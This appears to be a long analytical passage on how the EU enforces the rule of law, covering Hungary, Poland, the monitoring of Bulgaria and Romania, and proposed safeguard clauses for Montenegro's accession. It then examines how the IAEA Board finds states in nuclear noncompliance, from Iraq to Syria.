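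A government can often achieve its aim before the Court rules. In 2017 Hungary passed a law that threatened the Central European University in Budapest, which George Soros had founded. The Court ruled against the law in October 2020, but the university had already moved most of its teaching to Vienna. The radio station Klubrádió, which was critical of Orbán, lost its frequency in February 2021. Wahl records that the Court found the refusal to renew its licence unlawful in February 2026.

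Even a prompt judgment deals only with the measures named in the Commission's complaint. In June 2020 the Court ruled against a Hungarian law that made civil society groups register and label themselves as foreign-funded. Hungary repealed it in 2021, but two and a half years later parliament passed a law creating the Sovereignty Protection Office, with powers to investigate such groups, and the Commission had to start a new case. Wahl reports that in February 2026 Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court to find that this law also broke EU law. The Court had not ruled on it when Orbán left power.

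The Commission could bring broader cases that treat a group of laws as a single attack on the courts or the media. The April 2026 judgment supports this approach, because the judges considered the measures together as a coordinated series. However, a broad case would take longer to prepare, and a government could comply with parts of the judgment while disputing the rest.

### The Commission's choice over whether to sue

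No government can veto an infringement case, but the Commission can decide not to bring one, and neither the European Parliament nor the people affected can force it to. *Rule of Law Chickens Coming Home to Roost*, a 2024 Verfassungsblog commentary on the asylum fine, notes that infringement cases over the rule of law have been relatively rare.

The law does not require the Commission to prioritise serious breaches. According to *Systemic Criterion in the Use of Infringement Proceedings* (2023), the Commission need not distinguish between infringements by their gravity and can win a case over one with negligible practical effects. In January 2026 the Court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by voting against the EU's common position on cannabis at a United Nations meeting.

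Discretion is sensible because the Commission has limited staff and negotiation often solves a problem faster than a lawsuit. But the Commission also needs the governments it might sue to pass its laws and agree its budget, and they nominate its members. Article 259 lets one government sue another if the Commission does not, as the Czech government did over Turów, but governments dislike doing this for much the same reasons that they avoided voting under Article 7.

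### Poland's challenge to the primacy of EU law

Court enforcement relies on the principle that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. The Court established this principle in 1964, reasoning that the common rules would mean little if each state could override them with a later law. Members accepted the principle when they joined, but several constitutional courts have reserved the right to decide whether the EU has exceeded its powers.

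In March 2021 Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, asked the Constitutional Tribunal to rule on conflicts between EU law and the Polish constitution. The Tribunal held in July that Poland did not have to follow the EU Court's interim orders on the Polish judiciary. In October it went further and ruled against parts of the EU treaties, on the grounds that the constitution is Poland's highest law and that the EU had exceeded its powers.

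PiS could point to Germany, whose constitutional court ruled in May 2020 that the EU Court had exceeded its powers in a case about bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The Commission opened an infringement procedure against Germany too, but closed it in December 2021 after the German government formally committed itself to the primacy of EU law. The German judges had objected to one judgment about monetary policy, whereas Poland's Tribunal rejected the EU Court's basis for reviewing judicial independence, at the request of a government that was losing cases on that issue.

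In 2023 the Commission sued Poland over the Tribunal's rulings, and the Court decided the case in December 2025. It held that a member cannot use its constitution to avoid EU law and that national courts cannot decide for themselves where the EU's powers end. If they could, the same treaty would impose different duties in each country. The Court also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of irregularities in the appointment of its president and some of its judges. Maurice notes that the Tribunal was still unreformed in April 2026, more than two years after PiS had lost power.

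The Tribunal's rulings gave PiS a legal argument for refusing to pay the fines, but they did not stop the Commission from collecting the money. The Commission deducted it from payments it controlled and did not need a Polish court's approval.

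## Monitoring and safeguard clauses written into accession treaties

Article 7, the Conditionality Regulation and infringement cases apply to every EU member. The EU can also write special terms into a newcomer's accession treaty, and the newcomer has to accept them while the EU can still refuse it entry. Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007 under monitoring that lasted 16 years. Montenegro, which hopes to join in 2028, may enter under a treaty that lets the other members suspend its vote without unanimous agreement.

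The usual special provision in an accession treaty is a safeguard clause, which allows measures against a new member after entry. Croatia's treaty had three, covering the economy in general, the internal market, and justice and home affairs. According to European Western Balkans' *New safeguard mechanisms* (2026), the possible measures included suspending rights under EU law that were directly related to the new member's shortcomings. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) describes such clauses as a rapid reaction mechanism that the Commission can use at a member state's request. CeSPI, an Italian research institute, notes that they have so far applied only for the first three years after entry.

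### Sixteen years of monitoring in Bulgaria and Romania

By autumn 2006 the Commission still had doubts about Bulgaria's and Romania's courts and their efforts against corruption, but it had little left to threaten them with. Their accession treaty allowed the EU to postpone entry by only one year, so both countries were almost certain to join even if they did not comply.

The Commission recommended admitting Bulgaria and Romania on time and in December 2006 created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM). It set four benchmarks for Romania: a more transparent and efficient judicial process, an agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest, non-partisan investigations of high-level corruption, and measures against corruption in local government. Bulgaria had six, including one on organised crime. The Commission reported on progress twice a year at first and later about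 once a year. The mechanism would end only when each country had met its benchmarks.

The only sanctions attached to the benchmarks were the safeguard clauses. The Commission used the internal market clause against Bulgaria over aviation safety, but it never used the justice clause, which would have let other members stop recognising Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, including arrest warrants. This would have posed little threat to a corrupt minister and might even have helped a suspect who had fled abroad. The justice clause expired at the end of 2009, and after that the Commission could only publish reports.

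The EU had more effect where it could withhold money. In July 2008, on the same day as a critical report under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM), the Commission froze nearly €500 million of aid to Bulgaria because of fraud and poor management. The aid came from programmes for candidate countries that were still paying out, and the Commission froze it under the rules of those programmes rather than the CVM. That November, Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million because it had not fixed the problems before the deadline for signing contracts. The government lost the July 2009 election to a party that had campaigned against corruption, though the economy was also shrinking by then.

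The other source of pressure was the Schengen area, whose members have largely abolished checks at their shared borders. Admission requires unanimity, which gave existing members a second chance to refuse entry. Bulgaria and Romania had met the technical conditions by 2011, but the Netherlands and Finland blocked them that September. The Dutch government wanted to see positive CVM reports first, although no treaty made the CVM a condition for joining Schengen.

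Linking Schengen entry to the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) had the same weakness as other vetoes before entry, because a member state could block entry for unrelated reasons. In November 2022 the Commission concluded that Romania had met all its CVM commitments. Just over two weeks later, Austria vetoed Romania's entry to Schengen over irregular migration, which the benchmarks did not cover. The Commission formally closed the CVM for Romania and Bulgaria in September 2023, but checks at their land borders with other Schengen members ended only in January 2025.

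### Why Romania got further than Bulgaria

In Romania, an anti-corruption prosecution office created before accession became one of the most active in Europe. Its cases led to the conviction of more than 1,000 people in 2014, and a former prime minister, Adrian Năstase, went to prison twice. In Bulgaria, final convictions of senior politicians remained rare. The Commission nevertheless decided in October 2019 that Bulgaria had made enough progress to end the monitoring. The following summer, Bulgarians protested for months against corruption and the chief prosecutor.

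Romania and Bulgaria joined on the same day and were both subject to the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM), so the CVM cannot explain the difference between them. Romania had a specialised anti-corruption office with its own prosecutors and the support of successive presidents. Bulgaria's chief prosecutor controlled the whole prosecution service, and hardly anyone could hold him to account. Latvia's anti-corruption agency also outlasted accession, which suggests that entry conditions last longer when they produce an institution that can act independently.

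Even the Romanian institution was vulnerable. In January 2017 a new government issued a decree that decriminalised abuse of office where the damage was below about €44,000. It withdrew the decree after some of the largest protests since the fall of communism. In 2018 it had the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, dismissed, and the Commission responded with eight further recommendations. The dispute eased in 2019, after the leader of the governing party went to prison for corruption and the government fell. Protesters and judges could cite the CVM reports, and in May 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the benchmarks were legally binding. But the protests, the courts and the voters probably did more than the reports to stop the reversal.

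Critics of the Romanian prosecutors also had a serious case. The prosecutors had relied on wiretaps by the domestic intelligence service, a practice that the Constitutional Court ruled unconstitutional in 2016. A benchmark that rewards convictions of senior politicians gives prosecutors a reason to get those convictions by doubtful means.

### Croatia's monitoring ended at entry

To avoid another CVM, the EU made Croatia the first candidate to negotiate a separate chapter on the judiciary and fundamental rights, and it monitored the country between the end of the talks and accession. CeSPI lists judicial independence, minority protection and the handling of war crimes among the subjects. In October 2012 the Commission gave Croatia ten remaining tasks, and in March 2013 it reported that Croatia had completed them. Monitoring under the treaty stopped when Croatia joined on 1 July 2013, but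 the three safeguard clauses could still be used for another three years.

Three days before Croatia joined the EU, its parliament changed the law on the European arrest warrant to exclude crimes committed before August 2002. This protected Josip Perković, a former Yugoslav intelligence officer whom Germany wanted over the murder of a dissident in 1983. In September 2013 the Commission threatened to use the justice clause in Croatia's accession treaty and to withhold money for preparing the country's borders for Schengen. Croatia agreed to change the law, and it extradited Perković in January 2014.

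Croatia was an easy case for a safeguard clause because it had broken one specific rule, the remedy was a short amendment, and the Commission could act after consulting the member states, without their unanimous approval. The case shows that a credible threat can work quickly after entry, but it does not show that such a clause would have stopped a government from gradually taking over the courts.

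### The June 2026 paper by five founding members

Hungary's conduct made existing members more reluctant to admit new ones. CEP's *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026), from a Belgrade research institute, describes doubts about whether the EU could risk enlarging before it had effective ways to punish backsliding. Reforming Article 7 would require every member's consent and could take many years, so a 2023 proposal for admitting states in stages suggested putting stronger safeguards into accession treaties instead.

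Marta Kos, the EU commissioner for enlargement, took up this idea. She accepted that safeguard clauses were not new, but argued that stronger ones were needed because of the political situation and the lessons of earlier accessions. She told the European Parliament in April 2026 that Montenegro's treaty "should be the first of a new generation", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council's ad hoc working group responsible for drafting Montenegro's accession treaty*.

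In June, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed a template for future accession treaties in a "non-paper", an informal document that does not commit them to a position. They wanted a safeguard clause lasting more than three years, which the EU could use if there was "serious shortcoming or backsliding" in protecting its values, including democratic principles and media freedom. According to European Western Balkans' *EU members propose improved accession treaties to uphold support for enlargement* (2026), they also wanted countries to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office before entering the EU. BCSDN, a network of civil society groups in the Balkans, says the template also included a binding promise not to backslide and protections against foreign interference.

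The paper's most contentious idea was to limit new members' votes from the start. Alfapress' *EU prepares for enlargement, analysis by REL* quotes the paper as calling for a discussion of "temporary, transitional restrictions" where decisions need unanimity, such as foreign policy, the long-term budget and further enlargement. This would keep a newcomer from gaining a veto at entry, but because the restrictions would apply whether or not a state kept its promises, they would give it no reason to keep them.

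*Challenge accepted* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, supports strong rule-of-law clauses but criticises the paper's other restrictions, such as longer limits on labour-market access and further delays to full funding. It expresses doubt that they would work and says they could make membership less attractive. The external incentives model suggests that this loss of appeal is real but usually small. In the first section's example, membership could lose almost three quarters of its value before the government refused the reform. The restrictions matter more to a candidate that already doubts it will get in.

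### The Commission's October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission published *Preparing for a wider Union*, which set out how the EU could admit more members without first changing its treaties. It proposed a longer period for using the existing clauses on the internal market and on justice and home affairs. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reported that the Commission also proposed a new "institutional safeguard" for serious backsliding, which could suspend a state's voting rights in the Council in the worst cases. At the end of October, The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026) described an informal Commission document containing draft legal texts for the clauses.

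| | Article 7 | Proposed institutional safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | All members | New members only |
| Trigger | Serious and persistent breach of the founding values | Serious backsliding on commitments made at entry |
| Decision | Unanimous finding, then a qualified majority to suspend rights | Measures take effect unless a qualified majority rejects them |
| Heaviest measure | Loss of the Council vote | Loss of the Council vote |
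| Duration | Permanent procedure | 15 years after entry |
| Way out | Qualified majority lifts the suspension | Regular review of measures; the clause itself expires |

The trigger may be broader than a decline in democracy. In Times of Oman's *EU seeks ways to make expansion more palatable to members* (2026), Kos named two concerns, the rule of law and "sincere cooperation", a duty in the EU treaties to help the EU carry out its tasks. She said the possible responses included "reducing funding or restricting voting rights". According to BCSDN, she had earlier told POLITICO that safeguards might also apply if a new member obstructed EU decisions. That wording could cover a government that merely makes frequent use of its legal right to veto, and other members would have an interest in describing an inconvenient veto as backsliding.

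Reversing the vote makes it much easier for a measure to stand. If each of the 27 other governments had an even chance of opposing a measure against Montenegro, and they decided independently, at least 15 would support it about 35% of the time, enough for an ordinary qualified majority. Under the reversed rule the opponents need those 15 votes, so the measure would stand about 65% of the time. Counting population as well would widen the gap, because it makes any qualified majority harder to reach. Two allies could not protect each other under the reversed rule, and governments that abstained to stay out of the dispute would help the measure stand.

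The rule would move much of the decision to whoever proposes the measure. The EU has had a similar rule since 2011 for fining eurozone countries with excessive deficits, and the Commission proposes those fines. When Spain and Portugal became liable for fines in 2016, the Commission recommended setting them at zero. Governments cannot easily block a sanction under a reversed vote, but they can still press the Commission not to propose one. The Commission also wanted a reversed vote in the Conditionality Regulation, but the governments replaced it with an ordinary qualified majority during the negotiations.

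For a state as small as Montenegro, losing the Council vote would mostly mean losing its vetoes. With about 620,000 people, less than 0.2% of the EU's population, it would rarely decide a majority vote, but its veto over sanctions or the budget would count as much as Germany's. A government whose vote was suspended could no longer use a veto to bargain for the release of frozen money, which critics believe Viktor Orbán did in December 2023.

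### How long a safeguard would have to last

The duration matters because the three-year safeguard clauses that applied to Hungary and Poland expired before either country's steep decline began.

| Length of clause | Expiry for a 2004 entrant | Hungary, decline from 2010 | Poland, decline from late 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2007 | Missed | Missed |
| 10 years | 2014 | Covered for four years | Missed |
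| 15 years | 2019 | Covered for nine years | Covered for more than three years |

In November 2026 Ireland, as chair of the Council, proposed shortening the probation period from 15 years to ten, with a possible five-year extension. Governments were also divided over suspending votes, how to trigger the measures and monitoring before accession, according to Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026). Three days later, Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026) reported that governments were moving towards ten years.

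An extension would have helped little in Poland's case. In 2014 Poland had a good democracy score and a government friendly to the EU, so nobody deciding then would have had a reason to prolong its probation. A fifteen-year clause would have covered both countries, but a clause designed around two past cases may not suit the next one. A patient government could also wait for any clause to expire. Expiry would matter less if measures already in force could continue for as long as the problem lasted, as they could under Croatia's treaty.

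Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Commission also wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after accession. This would bring back part of the CVM, but with a serious sanction to back up the reports. By 7 December the governments were close to a deal that would allow them to suspend future members' voting rights for serious breaches. Euronews' *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* (2026) expected Montenegro's treaty to set the precedent.

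### Montenegro's demand for fixed criteria

Montenegro could not negotiate the safeguards, including the possible loss of its vote, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). In ordinary negotiating chapters, a candidate can ask for exceptions and transition periods. Member states also had reason to hurry. When their ambassadors began discussing the clauses in late October, The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026) noted the "time sensitivity" of Montenegro's talks.

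Montenegro did not reject safeguards in principle, but in July its ambassador asked for objective criteria (Euronews, *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says*, 2026). Jovana Marović, a former deputy prime minister of Montenegro, argued in an article summarised by BCSDN that treaties should define in advance how the EU will assess compliance and what corrective measures can follow. In BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (2026), she wrote that the clauses should reassure existing members without creating a prolonged second-tier membership.

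*Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, suggests that the treaty set clear triggers and a menu of limited, reversible measures. If the problem were public tenders, for example, the EU could check them before a contract was signed or make access to certain funds conditional. Penalties would then be smaller but more likely, and would come early rather than after years of argument.

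Fixed criteria would protect Montenegro from arbitrary treatment, but a future government would also know exactly what to avoid. Fidesz and PiS made many changes that were defensible one at a time. In its October document, the Commission called for clear grounds, objective evidence, proportionate measures and review by judges. These terms leave room for judgement. A workable compromise might attach small automatic measures to precise triggers, such as defying a court ruling, and reserve the loss of voting rights for a broader assessment that the Court of Justice could review.

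### Whether newcomers would be second-class members

Under the new clauses, a new member that adopted reforms like Hungary's of 2010 could lose its vote more easily than Hungary could. The legal scholar Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, compares the clauses to an Article 7 procedure for latecomers, with a broader scope and lower thresholds. He argues that they violate the equality of member states and the equality of EU citizens that underlies it. He also doubts their legal basis, because an accession treaty may make only the "adjustments" to the EU treaties that admitting a state requires.

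Corina Stratulat of the EPC accepts some inequality during a transition but considers 15 years too long for one, according to EUalive's *Enlargement review* (2026). She points out that the CVM was also meant to be temporary. Romanian politicians complained for years that the Commission monitored their courts while Hungary and Poland, which had joined earlier, escaped similar scrutiny. The EU partly addressed this complaint in 2020, when the Commission began publishing rule-of-law reports on every member.

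Defenders of the clauses can reply that no state has to join. A state that accepts the terms, perhaps after a referendum, gains a benefit it could not otherwise have. Earlier entrants also accepted unequal terms, such as the rule that let existing members keep out workers from the 2004 entrants for up to seven years. The safeguard places little burden on a government that intends to comply, and without it some parliaments might refuse to ratify Montenegro's entry.

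This reply works better for the state than for its citizens. Montenegro's current government can consent to the clause, but the people who might lose their representation in the Council are those living there ten years later, some of whom are now too young to vote. But every treaty binds later governments, and this one is meant to, since a safeguard that a new government could cancel would be useless. The objection is stronger when it concerns the existing members. Consent can justify penalizing Montenegro for taking over its courts, but it does not explain why Slovakia should escape the same penalty for the same conduct.

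Spieker's legal argument may have little practical effect. The Court of Justice held in 1988 that it could not review the terms of an accession treaty, because they rank alongside the founding treaties. Montenegro could more easily challenge a particular decision to suspend its vote.

Applying the new rules to every member would remove the inequality. In a paper on Ukraine's accession, the think tank Bruegel proposed using an accession treaty to introduce a new procedure for suspending members' voting rights, which would also cover existing members. A March 2024 commentary in Verfassungsblog objected that this would bypass the normal procedure for changing the EU treaties and conflict with Article 7. Every member would also have to ratify the accession treaty, and a government that expected to face the new procedure could refuse.

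Stratulat would keep the safeguard temporary and use the 15 years it lasts to strengthen enforcement against all members. Regular reviews would assess whether the common rules had become strong enough to replace it. But stronger common rules would remove some of existing members' own protection from enforcement, and these members would have less reason to accept such rules once the safeguard covered the newcomers they worried about.

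## How the IAEA finds noncompliance, with the cases from Iraq to Syria

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides by majority vote whether a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, so a single ally of that state cannot block a finding, as it can under Article 7. These safeguards are unrelated to the safeguard clauses in EU accession treaties. The IAEA can impose only weak penalties itself and depends on the UN Security Council for stronger ones. The Board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran in noncompliance. The next section covers Iran.

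### From an inspector's doubt to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to correct any noncompliance it finds, and it "shall report" the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The report to the Security Council is called a referral.

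Finding a state noncompliant usually takes longer than the Statute suggests (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert!*). Inspectors who find a mismatch between a state's records and its material first try to resolve it on site. If they can't, the question goes to their superiors in Vienna and then to the head of the safeguards department. The department head gives the Director General a monthly list of open problems, most of which have ordinary causes, such as broken equipment. The Director General may write to a minister or visit the country before telling the Board, and the Board usually asks for more inspections before it votes. These delays give states time to explain innocent discrepancies, but also to remove evidence of violations.

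Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sign safeguards agreements modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification. Paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state if inspectors cannot confirm that it has kept all its nuclear material out of weapons.

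The Board therefore does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb. The governments that negotiated the model thought inspectors were unlikely to find such proof. Carlson (2022) suggests in *IAEA safeguards* that the Board should ask whether diversion is more likely than not, and argues that a state's refusal to cooperate can be noncompliance in itself. Because the standard is low, a finding of noncompliance does not confirm that a secret weapons programme exists, as Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. Other governments may still treat it as confirmation.

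Neither document defines noncompliance, and the Board has never agreed on a definition. The IAEA's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which would cover both a form filed late and a hidden enrichment plant. Since 2003 the Director General has avoided the word in reports, using "breach" or "matter of serious concern" instead, and has left the Board to decide whether the facts amount to noncompliance.

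Lawyers also disagree about whether the Board must report a state after making a finding, because the Statute says "shall" and the model agreement says "may". The IAEA's lawyers concluded in 2003 that the Board could choose. Carlson thinks "may" was only meant to let the Board act without proof of diversion, and that a finding always requires a report. The negotiating history he cites supports him, but the Board has followed the IAEA's lawyers, waiting several months before reporting Iran.

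### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. Its timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing, with the shortest times for material that a state could put into a weapon soonest.

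| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

These quantities are planning targets, and a state that hides even a gram of plutonium still breaks its agreement. Some experts consider the quantities too high, because a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

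A bigger limitation is that the goals only help with material that inspectors know about. Checking a plutonium store every month will not reveal plutonium from a reactor that the state never declared. Most of the serious cases involved undeclared sites or material.

### How the Board votes and what it can do

Each Board member has one vote, and a finding needs a majority of those voting, not counting abstentions. An accused state that sits on the Board can vote on its own case, as Iraq did in 1991, but it has no veto.

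The IAEA Board found Syria in noncompliance in 2011 by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. Fewer than half the Board's members supported the finding. If all the abstaining members had voted against it, the resolution would have failed in a 17–17 tie.

If a state does not correct its noncompliance, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment that the agency or its members have supplied. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. A suspended state would still have to accept inspections under its safeguards agreement.

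These penalties matter to a country that relies on the IAEA for training or equipment, but they are unlikely to deter a government that wants a bomb. In June 1994 the Board suspended all but medical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. Findlay observes that the Board, fearing such a response, has tended to go to the Security Council instead of imposing its own penalties. In terms of the external incentives model, the IAEA can make a finding of noncompliance fairly likely, but S, the severity of the sanction, is low unless the Council acts.

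### The five findings

| State | What it had done | How it came to light | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret uranium enrichment and weapons work | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, foreign intelligence and inspections ordered by the UN | July 1991: 31 for, 1 against, 3 abstentions | Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the programme |
| Romania | Separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | Its new government reported it | June 1992: statement by the Board's chair, no vote | Referral for information only |
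| North Korea | Hid plutonium production and refused access to two sites | IAEA samples, then US satellite images | 1 April 1993: 28 for, 2 against, 4 abstentions | The Council asked it to comply; it tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | Secret enrichment programme and possession of weapon designs | Its own announcement, after talks with Britain and the United States | March 2004: resolution without a vote | Referral for information only; Libya gave up the programme |
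| Syria | Built a reactor without declaring it | Israeli air strike and foreign intelligence | 9 June 2011: 17 for, 6 against, 11 abstentions | The Council took no action |

Before the Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities without discovering its weapons programme. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers than they had under the safeguards agreement. Their second mission found the undeclared nuclear work. After Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq also admitted that in 1990 it had planned to make a bomb quickly from research-reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

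Iraq's case took much longer to close than to open. By 1997 the IAEA had found no significant gaps between Iraq's account of its nuclear programme and the agency's, but the United States did not want the agency to strengthen the argument for lifting sanctions. The Statute, like Article 7, has no procedure for declaring a state back in compliance. The Security Council lifted the weapons-related sanctions only in December 2010, after the Director General wrote that Iraq was cooperating well.

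Romania's breach involved only 100 milligrams of plutonium, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. The government that produced the plutonium had fallen in 1989, and the next government requested an inspection as soon as it discovered the material. Hans Blix, the Director General, nevertheless told the Board that small amounts did not excuse a state from its agreement. The Board reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes", a category that does not appear in the Statute.

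North Korea signed its safeguards agreement more than four years after the NPT's deadline. Inspections began in May 1992, and analysis of the plutonium soon showed that North Korea had produced it at times that did not match its declaration. The first mismatch in quantity was about 60 grams, below the 100 grams at which inspectors normally record a discrepancy. They reported it anyway after some debate, because they suspected there was more. In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite images of a suspected waste site, the first time a member had shown it intelligence. It demanded access to that site and one other. After North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the NPT, the Board found it in noncompliance.

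In May 1993, the Security Council passed a resolution that only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China objected to demanding compliance. The Council did not impose sanctions until after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, more than 13 years after the Board's finding.

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programmes. British and American experts had already visited more than ten sites there without telling the IAEA, whose Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained to both governments. The Board referred the case for information only, as it had with Romania, although Libya had been working on enrichment for more than a decade. Libya wanted assurance that nobody would use the referral to justify an attack, and other governments hoped that lenient treatment would encourage states such as Iran to confess. The Board declared in September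 2008 that the issues were no longer outstanding.

Only one of the five cases, North Korea's, began with the IAEA's own inspections. War exposed Iraq's violations, and foreign intelligence exposed Syria's. Romania and Libya admitted theirs, though Libya did so after Britain and the United States had learned of its programme. That is a poor record for a system meant to give early warning, but it may understate the value of inspections. They make it risky to take material from declared sites, which pushes a state towards building secret ones that take longer and cost more. The record also leaves out any states that inspections deterred from trying, because nobody can count them.

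### What Iraq changed in the rules

Until 1991, inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that states declared. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could demand a "special inspection" elsewhere if it had grounds for suspicion. The Board also began asking states to submit the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. The earlier rule had required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could have finished most of a reactor in secret without breaking its agreement.

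The larger change, the Additional Protocol, needed each state's consent. The Board approved it in May 1997 as a model for a second agreement that a state would sign alongside its existing safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear activities, from uranium mines to research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal particles of undeclared material.

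The protocol led South Korea to disclose secret experiments in 2004, while it was preparing its first declaration. But a state can refuse to sign, and states with secret nuclear work have the most reason to refuse. Syria had no protocol in force when it built its reactor.

### Why South Korea and Egypt escaped a finding

South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that scientists at a state institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned that the institute had also studied plutonium separation in the early 1980s and tested another enrichment method between 1979 and 1981. The government said it had not known about the experiments. In November the Board's chair described the failure to report them as a serious concern, but the Board did not find South Korea in noncompliance or refer the case to the UN Security Council.

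Egypt's case began when IAEA staff noticed scientific publications describing work that Egypt had not declared, including uranium conversion and experiments with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. Some of the work was up to 40 years old. After inspections, ElBaradei reported in February 2005 that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare material and facilities, but the Board again made no finding of noncompliance.

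Carlson gives the main reasons for restraint. Not every failure to declare material points to a weapons programme, and he sees signs of poor training and weak oversight in both countries. South Korea's experiments had stopped, the quantities were small, and both governments cooperated once the cases were open. Australia proposed at the time that the Board should reserve the word "noncompliance" for breaches that might affect international peace and security. Findlay objects that the Security Council should judge whether a breach has that effect, and that small amounts are a poor guide to how serious a breach is, since North Korea's discrepancy was small too.

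Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department during both investigations, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the Board had set an unfortunate precedent, partly for political reasons. South Korea had denied the plutonium work in 1999 and refused IAEA requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. It also lobbied Washington to stop the Board from treating it like North Korea or Iran, and American officials responsible for Korea agreed. The American ambassador told the Board that the case did not merit a referral.

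The decision on South Korea is hard to reconcile with the Board's treatment of Romania, which had separated less material in a single experiment and reported it promptly, but was still found in noncompliance. The Board could have recorded South Korea's breach without suggesting that the country was a danger by referring it to the Security Council for information only, as it had done with Libya eight months earlier. One defence is that the word "noncompliance" had become more damaging since 1992, because by 2004 governments were arguing over whether to apply it to Iran. But that defence implies that the political consequences of a finding influenced the Board's decision, rather than the seriousness of the breach. After sparing South Korea, the Board would have found it awkward to be stricter with Egypt.

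Even so, the threat of a report to the Board could influence a government. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008, Egypt's ambassador accused the agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, threatened to give the Board a full account of Egypt's earlier failures, and within days Egypt sent a conciliatory letter.

### Syria before and after Assad

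In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The United States waited until April 2008 to give the IAEA its evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors visited that June, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs and the destroyed building had been for missile production. It refused further access to the site.

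The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection. Olli Heinonen, then head of safeguards, favoured one, but ElBaradei saw no clear legal basis for it. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, later argued that a Syrian refusal would have greatly strengthened the case for a referral. The agency instead relied on satellite images, samples and a comparison with a North Korean reactor. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in noncompliance the following month.

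Russia voted against the referral, arguing that a destroyed building could not threaten international peace. The vote was much closer than those on Iraq and North Korea, which Findlay takes as a sign that the Board had become more political. The evidence also differed, because Iraq's programme was largely undisputed by July 1991, while the Board had to judge Syria on a building that no longer existed. The Security Council, preoccupied with Syria's civil war, never acted on the referral.

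Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors return. In August 2026 they began digging at a suspected site (Newsday, *UN watchdog excavates suspected Syrian nuclear site as Damascus pledges safeguards*, 2026). An IAEA report in early September found that Assad's government had been building a reactor (ABC News, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the reactor was nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

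The inspectors also found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal at a site the new government had declared to them, according to Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026). This is more than seven significant quantities. The Board's 2011 finding had concerned the reactor, not a hidden stock of uranium. In 2013 the IAEA had postponed a check of Syria's known material because the country was at war and the amount was small.

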